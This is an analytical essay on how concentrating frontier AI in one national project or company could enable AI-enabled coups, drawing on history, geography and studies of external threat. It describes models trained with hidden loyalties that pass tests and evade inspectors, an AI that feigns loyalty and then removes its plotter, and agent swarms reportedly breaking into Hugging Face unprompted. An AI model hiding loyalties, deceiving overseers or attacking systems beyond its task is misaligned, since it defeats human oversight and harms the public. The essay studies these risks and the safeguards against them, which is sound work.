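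In 2024 Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican theory to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in the journal *Isonomia Quarterly*. Rendall and colleagues cite their article among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Katzke and Futerman draw on it to argue that ASI may be incompatible with democracy. Republics have lasted by limiting despotic power, they write, and ASI would confer so much power that effective limits are hard to imagine. If no limits held, the best possible outcome would be an enlightened despot, and people founded republics so that they wouldn't have to hope for one. The argument applies to a democracy that wins the race as much as to a dictatorship. But it assumes that no limits would hold, and whether that is true depends on how a ruler would use AI and who could stop him.

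### How a ruler could come to need fewer people

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how AI could end that dependence. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is well beyond the systems of 2025.

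The first step is to replace people who might refuse. A general who plans a coup today has to persuade officers, who have to persuade their troops, and any of them may say no or warn the government. Robots that obey one person remove that obstacle. This can happen without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because tensions with a foreign rival are rising. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so some of the robots will follow an illegal order. Competition with the rival, which is supposed to protect democracy, therefore also helps to endanger it.

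A similar change could happen inside a laboratory. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers think this would make it less productive. The company then has a workforce that will follow legal but unethical instructions its former engineers might have refused.

That workforce could then build hidden loyalties into other AI systems. A chief executive could order the AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to the models they helped to build, and eventually the army might buy some of them. Robots running these models would pass their tests and follow the law until the day of the coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their real goals until they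 have a chance to act on them. Forethought expects armies to test their systems carefully, but a hidden loyalty may be very hard to find if the project that planted it has much better AI than the inspectors.

A few people could also gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI. Because the copies would work nights and weekends, they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate assumes that the AI needs no more computation than a human brain, which may be wrong by a large factor. But even a thousandth of the lower figure would be equivalent to 5 million workers who might all answer to one person and would not leak information to journalists.

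Such a workforce could design weapons, break into robots the army already owns, or plan a conventional coup. A coup might not require defeating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions whose leaders kept other units from intervening. Exclusive access could therefore be dangerous before any army has replaced its soldiers, whereas disloyal robots are a threat only once the state has put them in important positions.

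A regime installed by such a coup could also last. Ordinary dictators have to keep their supporters content, but a ruler with enough obedient machines could replace those supporters, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the strikers' work. If the coup took place in the leading AI country, the new rulers might go on to dominate other countries.

Several safeguards would have to fail before a leader could use AI to seize power. Soldiers and officials would resist being replaced, courts and journalists would examine the contracts, and many people would press for AI that puts the law above any leader. Forethought accepts that AI will not be slavishly loyal by default, but worries that leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems long before they think of seizing power, and often have the authority to get them. Better alignment research doesn't remove the danger, because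 an AI that does exactly what one person wants is ideal for a coup. Having several competing projects doesn't remove it either, although Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when there is only one.

### Strength abroad and control at home

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, as supporters of a race expect, whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States. That could be a company, a project director or part of the security establishment. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. They add that a race would make the project hurried and secret, with no public input, so winning would weaken the democratic case for having raced.

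The history of nuclear weapons suggests that strength abroad doesn't automatically bring control at home. American presidents have long been able to destroy any country on earth, but this has not let them rule the United States by decree, partly because a nuclear bomb is useless for arresting a judge or silencing a newspaper. With superintelligence, this particular restraint would disappear, because the same system could plan a war, watch dissidents, write propaganda and look for loopholes in the constitution.

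Another restraint could survive if no single person can use the system alone. Suppose that three officials must approve any unusual use, and that each has a 20 percent chance of going along with an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do is 0.8 percent. But requiring three approvals offers little protection if the president can dismiss each official who refuses and appoint another, so the restraint depends on who appoints the officials and who can remove them.

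Divided control can also block legitimate orders, which matters for the rivalry argument. If each of the three officials has a 10 percent chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate order, about 27 percent of legitimate orders will fail. In a crisis with China, the people running the project would have a strong argument for removing the requirement that all three approve, and they might be right about that crisis.

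Approvals of this kind control how people use a system, but a hidden loyalty is trained into it. Congress, the courts and the army might each have their own copy of a model, and all the copies might be loyal to the same person. Forethought therefore wants governments to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent providers, so that one corrupted model can't control everything. A centralised project makes this impossible because only one organisation trains frontier systems. Private companies could still adapt the project's models, but they would be starting from models that already contained any hidden loyalty the project had put there.

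Katzke and Futerman's claim therefore holds for a project that a few people control from training to use, but not for every country with superior AI. A country could be far stronger than its rivals while several institutions at home had comparable, separately developed systems, with none strong enough to overpower the others. That arrangement is harder to maintain if capability jumps suddenly, as Katzke and Futerman assume, because the first institution to make the jump would also be ahead of the others at home.

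### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic and its own government fought in court over who may decide what a military AI system is used for. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted that once it had bought a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

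Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed forcing Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defence needs. Days later, on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously used for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with it. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.

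Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March and ruled for the company on four of its five claims on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her order. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to models it had delivered, and that a company so critical of the Pentagon in the press could not be trusted with their integrity. Lin found that Anthropic had no such access to models in national security systems, and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. She also saw little sense in calling a company essential to national security one week and a saboteur the next. She thought officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for its "arrogance", and wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for doing so.

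The government was expected to contest the ruling, and a narrower suit about a different Pentagon rule was still before the federal appeals court in Washington.

The Pentagon's complaint still had some merit. Spill quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, as saying in March that officials had realised they were "dependent on this one provider", and that it wanted to bring its policy preferences into the middle of an operation. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president who uses weapons badly. The government's lawyers also said in court that AI models are so large and opaque that officials can't inspect them as they would hardware. That gives the government reason to care who trained a model, and citizens also have reason to care what the government does with it.

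Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to refuse and to say why in public, but it did not decide who should set the limits on military AI. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling didn't stop anyone from using AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company's refusal is a weak restraint if a competitor will agree. Congress would have to ban such uses to prevent them altogether.

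A private company that ran the country's only laboratory could have pressed its terms harder in the dispute, because the Pentagon would have had no other supplier. If the government had directed the only laboratory, an order from above would probably have settled the matter, and the public might never have heard of it. Anthropic could resist because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, its own customers and a constitutional right to criticise the government, none of which the director of a government project has.

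The courts also needed 27 days from the designation to block it provisionally and six months to issue the full ruling. That is quick for a lawsuit, and the government was still in place to obey the order. A court that took a month to rule would be too late to stop a sudden seizure of power.

### When something else would be worse

Some people accept that concentrated AI is dangerous at home but support it anyway because they think the alternatives, such as losing control of AI, are worse. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy between states with hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become the ruler. A human tyrant would at least need a habitable planet, which a superintelligence might not. Katzke and Futerman recall that when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the chance that the first atomic test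 would ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

Compton's ranking doesn't help the rivalry argument. Someone who thinks loss of control is worse than foreign rule has a reason to slow down even if the rival doesn't. The ranking supports a merger only if a merger makes loss of control less likely, and the evidence on that is divided. A coup and loss of control can also happen together. Forethought warns that a plotter might seize power using AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the AI might then remove the plotter.

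Others are more afraid that dangerous AI will spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that if capable AI hackers and virologists become widely available, terrorists will need far less skill to cause a catastrophe. One tyrant may be less dangerous than thousands of people who can each start a pandemic. The problem also grows with time, because better algorithms let people reach the same capability with fewer chips. A government that lets dangerous models spread early may later have to watch many more people.

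This is a good reason to keep some capabilities away from the public. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues for a plurality of AI builders, but still accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to make a pathogen. Several laboratories can hold such capabilities without releasing them to everyone. Four supervised laboratories that vet their customers would give terrorists much less than a published model would, while leaving a plotter at home with much more to overcome than if there were only one laboratory.

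The remaining alternative is foreign domination. Whether avoiding it justifies merging the laboratories depends on how much worse it would be than tyranny at home, and on how the merger changes the chance of each. Suppose the merger cuts the chance of foreign domination from 20 to 15 percent but raises the chance of a domestic dictatorship from 5 to 12 percent. It is then worthwhile only if foreign domination is more than 1.4 times as bad. Someone might well think it is, since foreign rulers might care less about the people they ruled, and a domestic dictatorship might keep some of the country's laws and customs. But if AI let either kind of dictatorship last indefinitely, the dictator's nationality would matter less to its citizens.

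The Bulletin article rejects the trade altogether. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but never at centralisation, because an authoritarian state is already built for it and faces no political backlash at home. It concludes that a democracy should compete through pluralism, which China can't copy without losing control. This argument goes too far if pluralism only means having many companies, because Chinese AI companies already compete fiercely with each other. China lacks companies that can openly refuse the government and win in court. Their ability to do so protects freedom, but the article doesn't establish that it also produces better AI.

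### Company or state

If a few people are going to control the most capable AI, some writers would rather they worked for the government. Aschenbrenner trusts the Constitution more than any company's board, and Ackerman wants to nationalise the industry to take it away from oligarchs. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposes that the president declare a national emergency and take just enough control of the leading companies to decide whether anyone builds "god-like" AI. It argues that the profit motive makes it impossible for companies to stop, whereas officials have sworn an oath to the Constitution.

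People inside the companies have had similar fears about each other. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, wrote to another founder, Elon Musk, opposing a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to, as Hall recounts in Reason (2026). OpenAI was then a small research organisation, and its products would not be worth much for years.

Congress could demand documents from a public project, voters could punish the government that ran it, and no shareholder would gain from rushing. But the New Republic's proposal relies on the president alone, acting under emergency powers that tend to outlast the emergency. An oath also has force only because officials and soldiers can refuse to obey someone who breaks it, and AI might replace those officials and soldiers.

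Each side also lacks something it would need for a coup. A chief executive may have the best AI but has no soldiers or police. A president commands both but depends on companies for the AI and on many people to carry out orders. While the two are separate, each needs the other's cooperation and can expose the other. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A centralised project under the president would bring all of them into one organisation.

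This weakens the case for nationalisation more than the case for regulation. A regulator doesn't need the power to direct a model's work in order to inspect a laboratory, fine it or block a release. Regulation can therefore give the government power over the laboratory without also giving it the laboratory's power over everyone else.

### Safeguards and who could enforce them

Institutions can contain a powerful AI project only if people outside it can find out when it breaks a rule and then act. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and making any centralised project coup-proof. It also proposes safeguards for companies, because it thinks they too could produce a dictator.

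One safeguard is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, called Claude's constitution and the Model Spec respectively. According to Lawfare, developers use these documents to choose training data, write examples and decide which behaviour to reward. Anthropic's document requires Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even when Anthropic itself makes the request, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article. If this training works, it would restore something like the check that soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders.

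But the company that trains a model to refuse can also train it to stop refusing. According to the same article, corporate ethics are unlikely to withstand the pressure of quarterly earnings. A government might also order a version without the restriction. Forethought proposes that AI systems doing AI research should refuse to plant hidden loyalties, and that information security should keep even senior executives from accessing models without safeguards. Those measures would stop an executive acting alone, but not one whose security staff were loyal to him or were machines he controlled.

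Outside evaluators could look for problems the project's leaders want to hide. To search for a hidden loyalty, they would need to examine the model itself, the data it learned from and the code that trained it. Testing only the finished model's behaviour would miss a loyalty that appears only on a particular day. Evaluators would also need powerful AI of their own, or they would be relying on the project's AI to check itself. Someone also has to guarantee their access, because a project that invited them in can ask them to leave when they find something. If the law gives them a right of access, the director of a private project would have to break it to keep them out, but the president might tell prosecutors to ignore the offence.

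Dividing access means letting other institutions use AI as capable as the project's own. *Locked Down* proposes that security measures should spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. A congressional committee with its own access could check the project's claims and look for plots. But as with the proposal to centralise only the initial training, the project could cut off anyone who used its computers, and a separate copy of the AI would give spies another target. A country that merged its laboratories mainly to protect their secrets will be reluctant to accept that risk.

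Congress can refuse the yearly funding that a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars needs. That power is greatest while the project is being built. Once the AI can earn large sums by itself, or the president can seize computing in an emergency, a vote to cut the budget may come too late. Congress also needs staff who understand the technology and are cleared to see secret work. Without them, members would have to take the director's word for what the money had bought. If the president's party holds the majority, Congress may not want to look closely anyway.

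Forethought proposes that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Many people would notice a breach of this rule, since robot battalions are hard to move from one commander to another in secret. Human officers could also enforce the rule physically, as long as the army kept enough of them. A fully automated army would have to rely on its machines to enforce the rule against their own commanders.

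Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some would be harder to remove, particularly those that no one person can switch off. It also thinks rivals have a reason to agree on protections now, because a company director or politician who doesn't know who will eventually control the best AI should want limits on whoever does. That reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead, so a government that plans to build a centralised project should set up the protections before the merger.

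American policy has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to deal with AI risks. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

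Public promises can still have some effect. An auditor may find a fault that managers missed, and a company that breaks its word in public may lose customers or staff. But a chief executive who intended to misuse the company's AI would have little to fear from an agreement the company could abandon. The accord also doesn't restrain the government. Trump said that he would name the person who oversees it, so if a president misused the technology, the overseer would be someone he had chosen.

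## How geography changes the case

A country that fears invasion may have to run risks at home that a safer country can avoid. Political writers have long used this idea to explain why some states became free and others despotic. If it applies to AI, how much power a country must give the people running its laboratories depends partly on where the country and its machines are.

Alexander Hamilton (1787), in *The Federalist 8*, used the idea to argue for the new American constitution. If the states separated, he wrote, constant danger would eventually make even people who loved liberty "willing to run the risk of being less free" and accept permanent armies. The weaker states would arm first, to make up for their smaller populations. They would also strengthen their executives, since war shifts power from legislatures to executives. Their stronger neighbours would soon copy them.

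An army also changes the country it protects. Hamilton argues that soldiers become more important than citizens where invasion is always possible, and that people who live where armies fight get used to having fewer rights. They see the soldiers as protectors, then as superiors and finally as masters. In a sheltered country, the army is small enough for citizens to resist, and rulers have no good excuse to enlarge it. Hamilton's example is Britain, where the sea and the navy made a large army at home unnecessary. He thinks Britain would probably have fallen under the absolute power of one man if it had been on the Continent.

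Hamilton wanted Americans to create similar protection through politics. Europe was far away and its American colonies were weak, so the states had most to fear from each other, and a union would remove that fear. He was campaigning for the Constitution, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger of rejecting it. But people who argue from rivalry often leave out the option he proposed, which was to end the rivalry rather than arm for it.

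Hamilton also answers the objection that the American states could do without permanent armies because the ancient Greek republics had fought constantly without them. He replies that Greek citizens were soldiers themselves, whereas modern citizens were busy with farming and trade, and modern governments could afford to pay an army separate from the people. An army of machines would be even more separate from the people than an army of paid soldiers.

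### Britain and Prussia

In the late nineteenth century, the British historian John Seeley turned the idea into a rule: the greater the pressure on a state from outside, the less liberty there is inside it. The German historian Otto Hintze developed it in 1906 by comparing Britain with continental states such as Prussia.

Prussia's lands were scattered across an open plain between stronger powers. From the mid-seventeenth century its rulers built a permanent army, and the officials who raised money for it grew into a bureaucracy that pushed aside the assemblies of nobles and towns. By 1740 Prussia had about 80,000 soldiers and just over two million people. England relied on its navy and a part-time militia, and left much of its local government to unpaid gentlemen. Parliament kept control of taxes, and from 1689 the law forbade a peacetime army without Parliament's consent.

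Hintze thought that the kind of force mattered as well as the amount. Because warships can't occupy inland towns or put down revolts there as an army can, Britain could be very strong abroad without giving its king the means to rule by force at home. AI is more like an army, because the same system can break into a foreign network and watch a country's own citizens. A country as sheltered as Britain could still use AI to acquire the kind of power over its citizens that Hintze associated with Prussia.

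### How quickly others can do harm

Daniel Deudney, a theorist who worries about both foreign attack and domestic tyranny, treats distance as only one part of a country's exposure. He calls people's ability to do violent harm to each other "violence interdependence", and it depends on technology as well as geography. Inoguchi explains that a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons can restrain violence. Where neither restraint exists, people have to create their own.

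Reilly (2007), in *The Long View*, describes how Deudney applies this to history. In earlier times, rivalry between states was rarely intolerable, and the balance of power in early modern Europe made it easier to bear. From the middle of the nineteenth century, industrial armies could do much more damage. Nuclear weapons then put whole populations in immediate danger. Technology can also make countries safer. Hamilton noted that invaders once arrived almost as soon as news of their approach, until fortresses and trained troops slowed them.

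American nuclear policy shows why speed matters. The oceans are as wide as they were in Hamilton's time, but a missile can now cross them in about half an hour. That leaves too little time for Congress to debate, so the president alone can order a nuclear launch.

The same reasoning supports a narrower conclusion for AI. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, so somebody must be able to disconnect a network without asking permission, but each company can have that authority over its own network. Training a frontier model takes months, which gives a board, a regulator or a legislature time to examine the plans. Speed would become a better argument for a single command if AI research accelerated so much that a country could lose its lead through a few weeks' delay. Even then, the argument would apply to emergency decisions and would not necessarily require one organisation to train every model.

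### Countries that don't fit the rule

Sheltered Britain had a powerful state, but control of it was divided. The historian John Brewer calls it a "fiscal-military state", organised to turn taxes and loans into armed force. In the eighteenth century it taxed its people more heavily than France did, employed thousands of officials to collect duties on goods such as beer, and sent press gangs to force men into the navy. But the king needed Parliament's approval for taxes, and lenders trusted a government that Parliament supervised.

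The sea didn't always protect Britain from military rule. After the civil wars of the 1640s, Oliver Cromwell ruled with the support of the army that had grown out of them, and for a time his generals governed England district by district.

Some exposed republics lasted for centuries, including the Dutch provinces, which bordered larger monarchies, and Switzerland, which lay between France and Austria. Deudney's explanation, in Reilly's summary, is that small republics could survive in isolated valleys, while sea powers such as Venice and the Netherlands could grow rich without a large permanent army. But the sea did not protect the Dutch from France. When the French invaded in 1672, the Dutch flooded their own land to stop them and made William of Orange their military commander and the leading official of the richest province. The emergency concentrated power, but the provincial assemblies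 survived.

Poland shows the danger of letting so many people refuse that nobody can organise a defence. A single member of its parliament could block a law, and its kings struggled to raise an army. By 1795 Prussia, Russia and Austria had divided the whole country between them. Its disappearance also suggests that some states look centralised partly because less centralised rivals did not survive. But Poland was also short of soldiers and money, and Britain shows that a parliament can supply both.

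Reilly finds further exceptions outside Europe. The Andes have as many mountains and valleys as Greece, but by the sixteenth century they contained one of the most centralised empires in history. The islands and valleys of East Asia produced nothing like the European republics. He also criticises Deudney for neglecting culture, because institutions that limit power work only if the people in them are reasonably honest and public-spirited. Exposure to attack makes concentrated power more tempting, and sometimes more useful, but a country's habits and laws affect how it responds.

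### Evidence from many countries

Political scientists have tested the idea on modern states. Gibler (2010) argues in *Outside-In* that when a foreign state threatens a country's home territory, even the opposition has good reason to support the leader. The leader then centralises power by using that support to reduce the number of veto players (people or institutions able to block a change of policy). Gibler finds that disputes over home territory differ in this respect from other international conflicts.

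Neighbours pose most of these threats. Gibler, in *The Territorial Peace*, cites research by Bremer finding that states sharing a border were 35 times as likely to fight each other between 1816 and 1965 as states that did not. Because a border stays in place during peace as well as war, it can't be the whole cause, so Gibler looks at territorial claims, past conflicts and increases in a neighbour's army. He argues that counting only wars would miss much of the effect of these threats, since governments often centralise power because they expect a war. He considers Pakistan, with its army-backed governments, typical of threatened states. He considers India a rare exception, although it faces the same dispute over Kashmir.

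The most direct test is *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals*, in which Karreth, Tir and Gibler estimated the threat to every democracy that had a land neighbour between 1946 and 2016. After accounting for uncertainty in the estimates and for other common causes of democratic collapse, they found that democracy failed more often in countries under high threat. Their explanation, which resembles Hamilton's, is that threat gives the executive more authority and the country a larger army, and that both weaken democratic institutions.

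This is good evidence of an association, but weaker evidence of a cause. Unstable regions may produce both hostile neighbours and fragile democracies, and a neighbour may press its claim because it sees a government collapsing. The study also covers only countries with land neighbours, so it doesn't compare them with islands. Most importantly for the rivalry argument, it measures what threats do to democracy, not whether centralising power made countries safer. It supports the concern about tyranny at home more than the case for a merger.

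Other studies find that a foreign threat can have some good effects. Gibler and Miller, in *External Threats, State Capacity, and Civil War*, looked at all states from 1945 to 1999 and found that a country was less likely to have a civil war if a neighbour claimed part of its territory. The risk fell further in the following years, which they attribute to the government having become more capable. Artabe, Chapa and colleagues (2023), in *External Threats, Capacity, and Repression*, found that threats had two opposite effects on repression in developing countries between 1980 and 2016. A threat directly increased repression, because leaders could use it as an excuse to attack their opponents, but it also led governments to build stronger institutions, which made repression less likely.

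*External Territorial Threats and Military Regimes* finds that countries exposed to territorial threats for longer were more likely to be ruled by a group of officers, but finds no significant link with rule by a military strongman. A national AI project might likewise give more power to a committee of security officials than to a single dictator. The committee's members could restrain each other, though that would not make them answerable to voters.

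None of these studies examined countries threatened mainly by theft or cyberattack. Gibler thinks territorial disputes have such strong effects because ordinary people fear that a foreign army will occupy their homes. Americans have little reason to fear this from China. If his explanation is right, rivalry over AI should create less pressure to centralise than a disputed border does, unless leaders persuade the public that the danger is just as close.

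### Data centres inside the United States

Distance does little to stop theft over a computer network. But AI also needs buildings, chips and electricity, which an enemy can destroy, blockade or seize. Paul Triolo warns in The Cairo Review that uncertainty about how close a rival is to AGI could lead a government to consider cyberattacks or military strikes on the data centres that train the best models.

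Dividing AI computing among several sites reduces the risk of losing all of it in a war but can increase the risks of interruption and theft. Suppose each site has an independent 20 percent chance of being destroyed in a war. A country with one site has a 20 percent chance of losing all its AI computing. With four equal sites, that chance falls to 0.16 percent, although the average loss is still a fifth of the total. But if a training run needs all four sites at once, the chance that an attack interrupts it is 59 percent. And if each site holds a copy of the weights, with an independent 10 percent chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 34 percent.

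An enemy would probably attack several sites at once, so dispersal would help less than in this example. The benefit would also depend on whether the surviving sites could work alone.

Data centres inside the United States are about as sheltered as such buildings can be. No rival could land an army and occupy them, and a missile attack on American soil would risk nuclear war. Less visible sabotage is more plausible, and threats against a rival's project usually begin with it. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at an electricity substation near San Jose, California. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries to attack air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. An attacker could target a data centre's power supply in a similar way, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace.

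This kind of exposure is a reason to use several sites with separate power supplies and spare equipment, but not to reduce the number of owners. Three companies with data centres in different states already have some of this protection, and a merged project that moved its chips to one campus would lose it.

The best argument for fewer sites is that guards, air defences and security experts are scarce. The government may be able to protect two places properly but not twenty. It could then require companies to keep their most dangerous models in those two places, where several companies could rent separate buildings behind the same fence. One attack might hit all of them, but no company would gain control of another's model.

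The risk of theft is also a reason to keep fewer copies of the weights. A merger would remove some copies, but a company that serves customers around the country needs its model in many data centres, however few competitors it has. If a model is too dangerous to copy widely, the government can restrict where anyone runs it.

### Chip factories in Taiwan

Taiwan is much more exposed. It makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and the strait between it and mainland China is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Triolo fears that if Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have. A blockade could stop production without Beijing having to capture a working factory, and new factories take years to build.

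Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the damage would grow over time. If American computing power normally doubled every year and Taiwan supplied all the new chips, a one-year stoppage would leave the United States with half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and a two-year stoppage would leave it with a quarter. China would also lose any chips it gets from Taiwan, directly or through other countries, but it might suffer less because American export controls have already given it a strong reason to build its own factories.

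Taiwan's exposure to attack is a strong argument for making AI chips in more places. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, has already started production in Arizona. Some Taiwanese worry that this could make their island less safe, because the United States has more reason to defend a country whose factories it can't replace. Moving production might reduce American losses in a war while making the war more likely.

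New factories would not make any country self-sufficient. Even if a factory in Arizona were safe from missiles, it could still run short of supplies, because the most advanced factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on materials and parts from several other countries. According to Triolo, the American export controls of 2022 pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute against their will, and by May 2025 China had retaliated with bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths.

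The number of American AI laboratories makes little difference to any of this, since three companies would wait for the same chips as one merged project. A merger would become more attractive once a blockade had started, because pooling existing chips would be one of the few ways left to train a much larger model. But a government could plan to requisition chips for one urgent training run, which would not require merging the companies' staff, secrets and future research.

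### Data centres in the Gulf

American companies also build data centres abroad, and the Gulf states offer them energy, money and quick permits. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That is about two-thirds of the power Berg and Ho think a national American project would need.

A data centre campus in the Gulf is within range of missiles and drones that could not reach Texas. In 2019 an attack on two Saudi oil facilities temporarily stopped about half of the country's oil production. Data centres are large, easy to find and dependent on power and cooling, so they would be difficult to defend against a similar attack.

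The host government could also cut off the electricity, send soldiers into the building or refuse to let the owner take its chips home. Its security services could help someone steal the weights. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips can make theft harder, but they give less assurance against a government that controls the building and has plenty of time.

Supporters of hosting abroad can answer that the United States needs more computing than it can quickly power at home, and that a Gulf state that can't work with American companies may turn to Chinese ones. Hosting can also give a state with no frontier developer of its own some influence. These are reasons to build some data centres abroad, but not to put the best models in them. A company could use them for ordinary customer services and older models, keep its most capable weights and most important training runs in safer places, and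 limit how much of its computing any one foreign country hosts.

The Gulf's exposure therefore favours using fewer foreign sites for the most sensitive work and dispersing everything else more widely. It has little bearing on how many companies should own the sites, because Abu Dhabi would still be within missile range if the American companies merged. A single owner might bargain more effectively with the host country, but the American government could negotiate the same terms for all its companies.

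Hosting a model abroad doesn't reduce the danger at home either. A model running in Abu Dhabi can act on computers in Washington in less than a second, whereas Britain's army in India was months away by sea and could not easily threaten Parliament. Whoever controls the model has the same power over Americans as if it were in Virginia, but an American court would find it harder to have it shut down.

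### Where the machines are and who controls them

When people call AI "concentrated", they may mean that many machines are in one place or that a few people control them. A country can have either without the other.

| | Few sites | Many sites |
|---|---|---|
| **One organisation in control** | A national project on one guarded campus. Easier to guard against theft, but one attack could stop it. | One company running the same model around the world. Hard to destroy, but a few people direct all of it. |
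| **Several organisations in control** | Competing laboratories on one protected base. One attack could stop them all, but none controls the others. | Competing laboratories with their own data centres. Hard to destroy, but with more places for thieves to try. |

The chip supply also shows the difference between where production is located and who controls it. Production is concentrated in Taiwan, but control is divided because TSMC needs Dutch machines and designs from American companies. If TSMC built factories on three continents, that would protect the supply from a blockade, but customers would still depend on one company.

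Hamilton's account of how fear changes a country also applies to AI, because people can fear a distant rival as well as a neighbour. Leaders can use that fear to remove checks on their power, as Gibler describes. The argument that geography shelters a country applies only in part. The oceans still make it hard to seize an American data centre, but they don't stop theft, and AI is much easier than a navy to use against the people it is supposed to protect.

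The claim that exposed states need a single command applies least well to AI. An army facing invasion has to act together, often on the same day. Laboratories can develop models separately for years, protect their own buildings and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. Exposure to physical attack is mainly a reason to spread out equipment, though the weights of the most dangerous models are an exception.

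Spreading out the machines can make concentrated control more dangerous. A model that runs in 50 places under one director is hard for a foreign enemy to destroy, but also hard for a court or legislature to shut down if the director refuses to obey. A government that disperses its machines to protect them from attack therefore has more reason to divide control over them.

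## How the size of the lead and the number of rivals change the case

A country that is far ahead of its rivals has less reason to rush, because it can use part of its lead to work on safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a wider gap between teams also makes the winner safer when all teams know each other's capabilities.

The leader doesn't have to spend its lead this way, and might instead try to stay as far ahead as possible and dictate terms to everyone else. The leader has less temptation to do this if its lead is small, because the rival could resist. A large lead can also frighten the rival. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window", which would give Chinese leaders a reason to act early.

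The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union did not attack to stop it from building more. But Stalin made the Soviet bomb project an emergency priority within weeks of Hiroshima, so the American lead did speed up its rival's work. The lead was also less threatening than a nuclear monopoly might suggest, because the United States had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was the largest in Europe. A state that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it completely would have less reason to hold off attacking.

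### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gives is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that summer. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the danger.

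Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists what these agreements might cover, from a ban on certain dangerous uses to a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants any such agreement to have strong verification, or to be so narrow that cheating would give no existential military advantage.

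China limits how far the second step can go. Amodei argues that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them. He also argues that those projects would neglect the precautions American companies take, and that even if they avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the United States and its allies to withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them from China, stop smuggling and remote access, and protect model weights. Kumari reports that Amodei expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years.

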